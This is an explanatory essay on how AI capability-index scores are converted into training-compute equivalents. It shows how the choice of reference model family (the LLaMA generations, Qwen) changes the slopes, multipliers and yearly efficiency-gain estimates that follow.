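# Choosing the reference models that convert AI capability scores into training compute

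## How a capability score becomes an amount of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the largest recent models have taken more than 10²⁶. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, become more capable when developers use more compute to train them or find better ways to use it. One way to put both kinds of progress on a single scale is to restate a model's ability as the amount of compute that an older set of models would have needed to reach the same level. If a new model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and models of the older kind would have needed 10²⁵ to match it, the new model gets five times as much out of each operation. The older models used for this comparison are called the anchor, and the result depends on which models those are.

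A training recipe is everything about how a developer builds a model apart from the amount of compute: the architecture of the neural network, the data, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters) and the rules for choosing the network's size. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share one recipe. Meta's LLaMA 2 family, from July 2023, has four models with roughly 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Because the recipe is the same, differences in ability within a family come mostly from compute.

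### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model gets a score between 0% and 100%. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, sometimes within months, so no single benchmark can measure long-term progress.

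Ho and colleagues, who work at the research institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on one common scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the institute's current scale. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep one, it goes from 25% to 72%.

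The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The method still works because the benchmarks have models in common. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these had too few links to the rest. They estimated every C, D and α together by least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

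The paper acknowledges that one number can't describe a model completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score would predict on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The fit is still decent. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average. An amount of compute derived from the score has the same limitation, because it reflects general ability across the benchmarks in the index. The same model might get a quite different amount based on coding alone.

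The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Both therefore have to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put Claude 2 at 1.40, the first GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Epoch AI also publishes a running version with newer data, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 to put values in a convenient range, and says it may revisit these numbers. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one ECI point equals about 0.042 of the paper's units. ECI scores have no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set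 a record of 174 in November 2026.

In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score, where least squares gives a single best fit. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch kept the logistic formula but now models noise by treating each benchmark score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1, and reports a 90% interval around each model's capability. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first changes perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend somewhat on this adjustment. The conversion to compute takes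 C as given and works the same way under either method, though any change in the scores also changes the compute estimate.

### From the score to an amount of compute

Neither version of the index uses any information about compute, so the link between the two has to come from a second fit. Take the models in the anchor, look up how much compute went into each, and plot capability against the natural logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability grows roughly in a straight line on such a plot. The line through the anchor's models is the reference curve:

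C = k ln F + b

Here F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is how much capability rises when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The constant b sets the height of the line, and it is higher for a better recipe, which reaches the same capability with less compute. The 2025 paper's central value of k is 0.168, an average over three LLaMA families. At that slope, doubling compute adds 0.12 units of capability and multiplying it by ten adds 0.39.

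Turning the equation around gives the compute at which the reference curve reaches any given score:

compute equivalent = exp((C − b)/k)

Many writers call this effective compute. Dividing it by the compute that the developer actually used gives the model's multiplier:

multiplier = exp((C − b)/k) / F

Suppose the reference curve has a slope of 0.168 and reaches a score of 1.2 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a later model scores 1.6. The difference of 0.4 corresponds to a factor of exp(0.4/0.168), or about 10.8, so the later model's compute equivalent is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the multiplier is the ratio of the two, 5.4. An anchor model exactly on the curve has a multiplier of 1.

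The multiplier equals exp(h/k), where h is the model's height above the reference curve at its own level of compute. In the example, h is 0.28. Because k is in the denominator of the exponent, modest errors in k change the multiplier a lot. For the same h, halving the slope k would square the multiplier, raising it from 5.4 to about 29.

Dividing by F requires some judgement about which compute to count. Ho and colleagues counted the final training run and excluded distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs and so benefit from compute that isn't in their own total. They could not do the same for models trained on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, because developers rarely disclose how much they use. As a result, the multipliers for many recent models are probably somewhat too high.

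The compute a model uses to answer questions also complicates the conversion. In an earlier table of ECI scores, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 136.22 without extended thinking and at 139.22 with a large thinking budget. Three ECI points are about 0.13 of the paper's units. At a slope of 0.168, that difference doubles the compute equivalent. Both scores come from the same training run, so the model has two multipliers, and anyone who quotes one should say which setting it refers to.

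### Two yearly rates

Compute equivalents support two measures of the pace of progress that are easy to confuse. The capability frontier is the set of models with the highest scores at a given date. The yearly growth of compute equivalents is the factor by which the frontier's compute equivalent rises in a year, whatever the cause. The yearly efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score falls in a year. It excludes progress that comes from developers spending more.

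The relation between them follows from the definition of the multiplier. A model's compute equivalent is its multiplier times its actual compute. Compare the best model of one year with the best model of the next, and the compute equivalent has grown by the growth of the multiplier times the growth of actual compute. If better recipes raise b by Δb over the year and leave k alone, the multiplier grows by exp(Δb/k). The compute needed for any fixed score, exp((C − b)/k), falls by exactly the same factor. Therefore:

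growth of compute equivalents = efficiency gain × growth of physical compute

The 2025 paper has figures for the first two terms. Scores at the capability frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which at a slope of 0.168 makes compute equivalents grow by exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times a year. The paper's confidence interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a range of 15 to 54 times even if the slope is exactly right. For the efficiency gain, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range around this central estimate is very wide, from 1 to 50, largely because k is uncertain.

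Dividing 26 by 6 gives a yearly growth factor of about 4.5 for physical compute. I would not rely on this figure, because it comes only from the division and the two trends come from somewhat different sets of models.

The equation assumes that new recipes raise the line without changing its slope, k. If a recipe also changes k, it saves more compute at one scale than at another, so there is no single efficiency gain to multiply by. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but, for lack of data, assume it doesn't happen.

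### Two things that go by the name of anchor

Epoch calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 the "anchor models" of the ECI, and the 2025 paper also uses the word "anchor" for WinoGrande. These scale anchors fix the zero and the unit of the capability scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale, but they don't affect compute equivalents.

To see why, suppose that someone converts every score to a new scale, C′ = sC + t, where s and t are constants. Refitting the reference curve on the new scale gives a slope k′ = sk and a height b′ = sb + t. The exponent in the formula is then

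(C′ − b′)/k′ = (sC + t − sb − t)/(sk) = (C − b)/k

and both constants have dropped out. The figures above show the same thing. On the paper's scale GPT-4 is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.21/0.168 is 1.25. In ECI points the gap becomes 5.0 and the slope becomes 4.0, and the ratio is still 1.25. Either way, the newer model's compute equivalent is about 3.5 times the older one's.

This holds only for a change of units, because estimating the scores again from different data can change the gaps between models. The earlier Epoch AI table, from a fit to 147 models, has GPT-4 at 125.69, 4.3 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the slope still at 4.0, that gap changes the factor from 3.5 to 2.9.

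A compute anchor is the set of models that the reference curve runs through. From here on, "anchor" alone means a compute anchor. Changing the anchor doesn't change any capability scores, but it does change k and b, and those changes don't cancel out. For example, Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 when they pooled all models with known compute, but 0.168 when they used the LLaMA families.

There are three main kinds of compute anchor. The first is a single fixed recipe, such as the one behind LLaMA 2. A score's compute equivalent is then the training compute needed to reach it by scaling up that recipe and changing nothing else. The second is all the models of one year, with the line running through good and bad recipes alike. The third is the current frontier, which converts every score, old or new, into the compute that the best present methods would need to reach it. This anchor has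 to be updated whenever the frontier moves.

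## What changes when the anchor changes

Changing the anchor from A to B changes the reference curve used to convert scores, from one with slope k_A and level b_A to one with slope k_B and level b_B. The compute a developer actually used to train a model stays the same, so any change in the model's multiplier comes from its compute equivalent.

### Same slope, different level

Suppose both lines have the slope k, but B's is higher because its models had a better recipe. For a model with score C

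compute equivalent under A / compute equivalent under B = exp((C − b_A)/k − (C − b_B)/k) = exp((b_B − b_A)/k)

This factor doesn't depend on the score, so it is the same for every model. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, replacing an anchor with one whose recipe is a year better divides every multiplier by about 6. A multiplier of 12 becomes 2, and a multiplier of 3 becomes 0.5, which means the model gets less out of its compute than the new anchor's recipe would.

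Changing the anchor doesn't affect the yearly growth of compute equivalents, because that growth is the ratio of two compute equivalents and the change multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The yearly efficiency gain is unaffected for the same reason. Similarly, when economists express wages in 2020 dollars instead of 2010 dollars, the amounts change but the growth rates don't.

### Different slopes

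When the frontier's score rises by ΔC, the logarithm of its compute equivalent rises by ΔC/k. Changing the slope therefore rescales the logarithm of growth:

ln(growth under B) = (k_A/k_B) × ln(growth under A)

Halving the slope squares the growth factor, just as it squares a multiplier, so growth of 10 times a year under A becomes growth of 100 times a year under B.

Multipliers no longer change by one common factor. Two lines with different slopes cross at some score C*, where both recipes need the same amount of compute. At other scores

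multiplier under B / multiplier under A = exp((C − C*) × (1/k_B − 1/k_A))

If B has the smaller slope, it assigns higher multipliers than A to models above C* and lower multipliers to models below it. With slopes of 0.20 for A and 0.12 for B, the ratio of B's multiplier to A's grows by a factor of 28 for each unit of capability.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the first GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (2.65) are 1.05 units apart. With the slope of 0.20 that they found for LLaMA 2, this gap is worth exp(1.05/0.20), or about 190 times as much compute. Their slopes for the other two LLaMA families and for the pooled models give very different answers:

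| Anchor | Slope k | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Frontier rising 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 120× | 12× a year |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 190× | 16× a year |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 340× | 21× a year |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6,300× | 98× a year |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about three times as much. Better methods have to account for the rest of the gain in capability. GPT-5's multiplier is about 60 times GPT-4's on the LLaMA 2 slope and about 2,000 times on the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

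All these figures come from extrapolating the reference curves. In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the best model of the first LLaMA family has 109 ECI points, the best LLaMA 2 model has 114 and the best LLaMA 3.1 model has 128. GPT-4 has 126 and GPT-5 has 150. No LLaMA model came close to GPT-5, and only the LLaMA 3.1 family reached GPT-4's level. The figures therefore assume that each line stays straight far beyond its last model. If the real curve flattens, the compute needed would be even larger.

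The difference between the estimates also grows as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, about the same as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 slopes give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 33 for the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by a factor of roughly 950 for the jump from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

### How errors in the slope grow

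The same sensitivity makes measurement error a problem even after someone has settled on an anchor. Because ln(growth) = ΔC/k, a small percentage error in the slope k is multiplied by ln(growth) when it carries over to growth. At a slope of 0.168, the frontier's yearly growth is 26 times, and ln(26) is about 3.3, so a 1% error in the slope shifts the yearly figure by about 3.3%. Growth is 38 times a year if the true slope is 10% lower and 20 times if it is 10% higher. The error has a larger effect on the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because that jump is larger. It corresponds to about 520 times as much compute at a slope of 0.168 and about 1,040 times at a slope 10% lower.

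Errors of this size are realistic, because new benchmark data can change the estimated scores of the anchor's own models. The smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models are 19.2 ECI points apart in the December 2025 scores, but 15.2 apart in the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026. Meta trained all four LLaMA 2 models on the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. A line through the four has a slope of about 7.0 points in the earlier scores and 5.5 in the later ones. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 barely changed, from 24.2 to 23.8 points, but the compute multiple it converts to rose from about 31 to about 77. The slope of 0.20 that Ho and colleagues found for the same family is equivalent to 4.8 points, which gives the 190 in the table. All three results use the same four reference models and the same amounts of compute.

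The yearly efficiency gain has the same problem, since it equals the growth of compute equivalents divided by the growth of physical compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did the equivalent calculation using the length of tasks that models can complete as the measure of ability. They divided the growth in the logarithm of task length by a slope, subtracted the growth in the logarithm of compute, and got an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. They estimated the slope from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and advise caution about applying the result more widely.

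Averaging over several anchors is an obvious remedy, but the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Averaging the slopes, as Ho and colleagues did, gives the figure of 26 times a year. Averaging the three families' growth factors (16, 21 and 98) gives 45, and averaging the logarithms of those factors gives 32. For the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the three methods give about 520, 2,300 and 740. The results differ because the growth factor rises faster and faster as the slope shrinks, so the family with the smallest slope dominates any average of growth factors.

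Averaging slopes makes sense if the three families are noisy measurements of one slope that all recipes share. If the recipes gain differently from compute, the average describes a recipe that nobody has used, and it would be clearer to report the three results separately. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. Leaving it out would raise the average slope to 0.19 and lower yearly growth from 26 times to 18 times.

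### Conclusions that survive a change of anchor

The algebra sorts the usual conclusions as follows, provided that the reference curves are straight and rise with compute:

| Conclusion | New level, same slope | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| Order of models by score or compute equivalent | Survives | Survives |
| Relative size of two jumps, measured in log compute | Survives | Survives |
| Ratio of log growth before and after a break | Survives | Survives |
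| Yearly growth of compute equivalents | Survives | Changes |
| Yearly efficiency gain | Survives | Changes |
| Order of models by multiplier | Survives | Can change |
| Size of a model's multiplier | Changes | Changes |

Changing the anchor doesn't change the order of the models, because a higher score always corresponds to more compute on a rising curve. It also doesn't change the relative sizes of jumps in the logarithm of compute, because every jump in score is divided by the same slope. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 2.16, which is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its compute equivalent is also 53% of the way on a log scale, whether GPT-5's is 190 or 6,300 times GPT-4's.

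#### The acceleration of 2024

The third row of the table matters for a finding about the pace of progress. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with a single bend. The fit was best with the bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. Ho and colleagues found a break at about the same time in their own scores, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Converted to compute with their slopes, the break looks like this:

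| Slope k | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.8× a year | 31× a year | 1.96 |
| 0.18 | 7.1× a year | 46× a year | 1.96 |
| 0.12 | 19× a year | 310× a year | 1.96 |

The yearly factors differ by up to ten times between anchors, but the last column is the same for all of them. The doubling time of compute equivalents fell by half in every case, from 4.7 to 2.4 months on the first slope and from 2.8 to 1.4 months on the last. The slopes cancel only if both periods use the same anchor, not an old one for the early years and a new one for the later years.

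The result doesn't carry over to the efficiency gain, because the growth of physical compute doesn't depend on the anchor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If it grew by a factor of 4.5 a year both before and after the break, then a slope of 0.20 implies that the efficiency gain rose from 1.3 to 7 times a year, which made its logarithm 7.6 times as large. A slope of 0.12 implies that the gain rose from 4.2 to 69 times a year, which tripled its logarithm. Efficiency gains sped up under both anchors, but the size of the speedup depends on which anchor is used.

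Whether capabilities really accelerated is a separate question, which depends on the benchmarks and the statistics. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Later evidence makes a false alarm less likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of trend on four measures of ability. Three measures, including the ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In the September 2026 data, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points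 a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The ratio between these rates, 2.3, is the same under every straight reference curve.

#### Ranking models by multiplier

Take two models, one of which used more compute and got a higher score. The larger model has the higher multiplier only if its extra score is worth more compute on the reference curve than its developer actually added. With a score difference ΔC and compute F₁ and F₂, the condition is

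ΔC / ln(F₂/F₁) > k

The left side is the slope of the line between the two models. The larger model comes out ahead if this line is steeper than the reference curve, and the smaller one does if it is shallower.

The anchor determines which of two models OpenAI released in August 2025 has the higher multiplier. Epoch AI's December 2025 data list GPT-5 at 150 points and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 139.6 points and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-5 used about 13.5 times as much compute. Its lead of 10.4 points, or 0.44 in the 2025 paper's units, corresponds to 8.8 times as much compute at a slope of 0.20 and 11 times at 0.18, so gpt-oss-120b has the higher multiplier at both slopes. At a slope of 0.12, the lead corresponds to 38 times as much compute, and GPT-5's multiplier is nearly three times as high as gpt-oss-120b's. The multipliers are equal at a slope of about 0.168,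 which is also the central value of Ho and colleagues.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and this uncertainty alone can change which model has the higher multiplier. At the bottom of the range GPT-5 has the higher multiplier on all three slopes, and at the top gpt-oss-120b does. Better compute data would not remove the dependence on the anchor in general, because smaller slopes favor larger models. The efficiency frontier, the set of models with the highest multipliers, can therefore have different members under different anchors.

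Some pairs of models keep their order under any rising curve. GPT-5 scores higher than xAI's Grok 4 (147.4 points) and used much less compute than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so GPT-5 has the higher multiplier whatever the slope. Two models trained with the same amount of compute also keep their order, because only their scores determine which multiplier is higher.

A measure with no reference models still depends on a slope. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes a method for training models at lower cost, defines "intelligence per compute" as (1 − S)^(−1/α)/F, where S is a model's average benchmark score between 0 and 1, F is its training compute and α sets how quickly the compute needed for further gains rises. If the capability score is −ln(1 − S), this is a multiplier with slope α. Suppose one model scores 60% and another scores 80% with eight times the compute.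 The second model's error rate is half the first's, which is equivalent to four times the compute if α is 0.5 and 16 times if α is 0.25. The first model therefore ranks higher if α is 0.5 but lower if α is 0.25.

#### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

A conclusion can also use the slope and still be fairly insensitive to it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or training compute, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

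- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the ECI points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1, which is the slope k

They set the first quantity to 1, based on estimates that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They take a slope of 6.5 points from a regression across models. One more ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff and a 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the effect of each point to be growing.

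With the slope of 0.168 from Ho and colleagues, equal to 4.0 points, the threshold rises to 25%. But that slope also implies that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, while the calculation assumed threefold. Using both this slope and sixfold growth brings the threshold back to 15%. The slope k nearly cancels because the growth rate of efficiency is Δb/k, and multiplying it by k leaves Δb, the yearly rise in the level of the frontier. The estimate of Δb still depends somewhat on the anchor, ranging from 0.26 for LLaMA 2 to 0.40 for LLaMA 3.1, which gives thresholds from 18% down to 12%. The estimated 9% is below all of them, but only by about three percentage points with LLaMA 3.1 as the anchor.

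## One fixed training recipe as the anchor

Most of the slopes used so far come from single model families, because compute and recipes tend to improve together. A developer that uses five times as much compute as last year usually has better data and a better architecture as well, so a regression across the whole field can't easily separate their effects on scores. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated their main slopes within families, where the recipe stays the same.

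A single recipe also gives a compute equivalent a definite meaning that an experiment could test, though nobody is likely to run one. Placing a later model at 10²⁵ FLOP on the LLaMA 2 curve means predicting that Meta could have matched it by training a larger LLaMA 2 with that much compute.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this idea into a formula in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to forecast abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models, such as multi-digit arithmetic, without training new models. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first combination, PC-1, is roughly a weighted average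 of all eight benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of that variation.

For each task they wanted to forecast, they combined the top three components into one number, P. They then fitted a line through the models of a reference family f, P = w ln F + b, and solved it for compute:

ln(f-equivalent FLOP) = (P − b)/w

This is the compute equivalent defined earlier, with P in place of C and w in place of k, except that P depends on the task. A model that is unusually good at programming has a higher Llama-2-equivalent compute on a coding task than on a general knowledge test, whereas a capability index gives it a single figure for all tasks.

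Ruan and colleagues chose LLaMA 2 because it was the most representative and widely used open family at the time. They used it mainly to give the horizontal axis of their graphs readable units. They fitted their curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest LLaMA 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested them on 30 larger ones. The forecasts would have been equally good with any other reference family, because the curves predict performance from P, and converting P to FLOP only relabels the axis.

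The reference family matters more when the question is about compute itself. The paper redrew its curves with several model families as the reference, to compare how much compute each needs before it benefits from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning. Most families looked similar, but Microsoft's Phi models, which learn largely from synthetic text, began to benefit at much lower compute and then improved more slowly as compute increased.

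The lines fit well. Ruan and colleagues plotted PC-1 against the logarithm of compute for twelve families, and compute accounted for 94% to 100% of the variance within each. (The perfect fit belongs to LLaMA 2, for which they had only three models.) The slopes were very different, though:

| Family | Rise in PC-1 for ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.52 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 |
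| LLaMA | 0.38 |
| Qwen | 0.32 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| StarCoder | 0.19 |
| Pythia, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 0.16 |
| OPT | 0.13 |

A lead of 0.26 on PC-1 corresponds to about three times the compute on the LLaMA 2 line and a hundred times on the OPT line. Part of this difference comes from the benchmarks. Meta's OPT models score around 25% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. PC-1 adds up raw percentages without the logistic correction in Epoch AI's index, so it hardly changes while a benchmark is still too hard for the models. The OPT slope therefore probably understates what those models gained from compute.

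The lines for the first two LLaMA families have different slopes and cross at about 10²³ FLOP, so the multiplier for converting LLaMA compute to LLaMA 2 compute changes with scale. The smallest LLaMA model used 4.0 × 10²² FLOP, equivalent to about 5.1 × 10²² FLOP with the LLaMA 2 recipe, a multiplier of 1.3. The largest used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a multiplier of 0.6.

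Even within a model family, the training recipe is only approximately constant. Ruan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and their table of models includes examples. Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Alibaba used 2.4 trillion tokens for the smallest Qwen1.5 models, 4 trillion for the middle sizes and 3 trillion for the largest. By contrast, Meta trained every size of LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

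### What the slopes imply for efficiency gains

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families. They fitted a slope to each, used that slope to work out the level b of the other models, and measured how fast b rose at the capability frontier. Since developers don't always disclose distillation, they repeated the analysis with distilled models included, which let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

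| Anchor | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | Gain with distilled models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10) | 5× (3–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10) | 3× (2–7) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50) | 20× (8–40) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | – | – | 8× (4–20) |
| Average slope, three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | – |
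| Average slope, all four families | 0.1625 | – | – | 5× |

Adding the distilled models changes little. The choice of family changes the central estimate by a factor of five.

A smaller slope raises the efficiency gain in two ways. Because b = C − k ln F, a smaller k credits less of the frontier's progress to compute and more to better recipes, so b rises faster. The gain is exp(Δb/k), and dividing by the smaller k raises it again. With LLaMA 2's rise in b and LLaMA 3.1's slope, the gain would be about 9 times a year. The faster rise in b accounts for the rest of the way to 20. (The table's figures for LLaMA 3.1 actually give 28, because they are rounded. Values of 0.396 and 0.124 would give 24, which is 20 to one digit.)

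The intervals understate the total uncertainty. They come from the scatter of b around its trend and treat each family's slope as exactly known, although each slope is based on only four models. The LLaMA 3.1 slope has even less support, because Meta released that family in only three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), so the fourth point has to be a variant or a close relative.

Four points give an imprecise estimate of a slope even when they lie close to a line. If compute accounts for 98% of the variance among four models, as it does for LLaMA on PC-1, the standard error of the slope is about 10% of its value. With four points and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, or ±43%. For a slope of 0.18, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.26. That range contains the slopes of all four families in the table, so on these data alone the differences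 between them could be noise.

### The low slope of LLaMA 3.1

In each of the three LLaMA families, the largest model scores a little under half a unit of capability above the smallest. The largest LLaMA 2 model used ten times the compute of the smallest, and in the first LLaMA family the ratio was about 14. In LLaMA 3.1 it was about 50, and Ho and colleagues write that they don't know why.

The benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues collected allow a rough check of whether the low slope is real. They include scores for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models of LLaMA 3, the April 2024 release just before LLaMA 3.1. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), equal α(C − D). Along a family's reference curve, they rise by αk for each unit of ln F. The benchmark's slope α is the same for every model, so dividing LLaMA 3's rise per unit of ln F by LLaMA 2's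 gives the ratio of the two families' slopes.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 2, 7B to 70B | LLaMA 3, 8B to 70B | Slope of LLaMA 3 relative to LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% to 29.9% | 38.4% to 52.4% | 0.57 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.8% to 69.8% | 66.5% to 79.2% | 0.64 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.7% to 87.3% | 82.0% to 88.0% | 0.74 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 74.0% to 83.7% | 77.1% to 85.3% | 0.98 |

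Both families also have results on two more benchmarks. The ratio is 0.75 on XWinograd, a multilingual test similar to WinoGrande, and 0.28 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All six ratios are below 1, and the slopes of 0.12 and 0.20 in the capability index have a ratio of 0.6. With two models per family, any one of these ratios is noisy, but together they suggest that the LLaMA 3 generation gained less from compute than LLaMA 2, and that the low slope doesn't just come from how Epoch AI's index combines its benchmarks.

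Meta trained every size on about the same amount of text, 15 trillion tokens, but this doesn't seem to explain the low slope. LLaMA 2 also used equal token counts, and it has the highest slope of the three. Equal counts should also make the line steeper, because they lower the smallest model's point the most. A model scores lower for its compute the further it is from the most compute-efficient balance, usually estimated at around 20 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 210.

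The family also extends to an unusually large size, 405 billion parameters, which would flatten its line if capability grows more slowly with log compute at very large scales. This might contribute to the low slope, but it can't be the whole cause unless the slowdown starts well below the largest model. The comparison above excludes the 405-billion-parameter model, and the slope is already low between 8 and 70 billion.

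Benchmark saturation probably explains part of the gap. The logistic formula corrects for scores that approach 100%, but many benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. The formula therefore underrates models near that lower ceiling, and LLaMA 3 is closer to it than LLaMA 2. This could easily account for some of the gap on MMLU and HellaSwag. It can't account for the gap on HumanEval, where the larger LLaMA 3 model solves only about half of the problems and the ratio is even lower. The capability index wasn't saturated at that level either, since later models score far above LLaMA 3.1 on it.

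The remaining suspicion is that the smaller models were distilled without disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distilling the smaller models raises the left end of a family's line and so makes it flatter.

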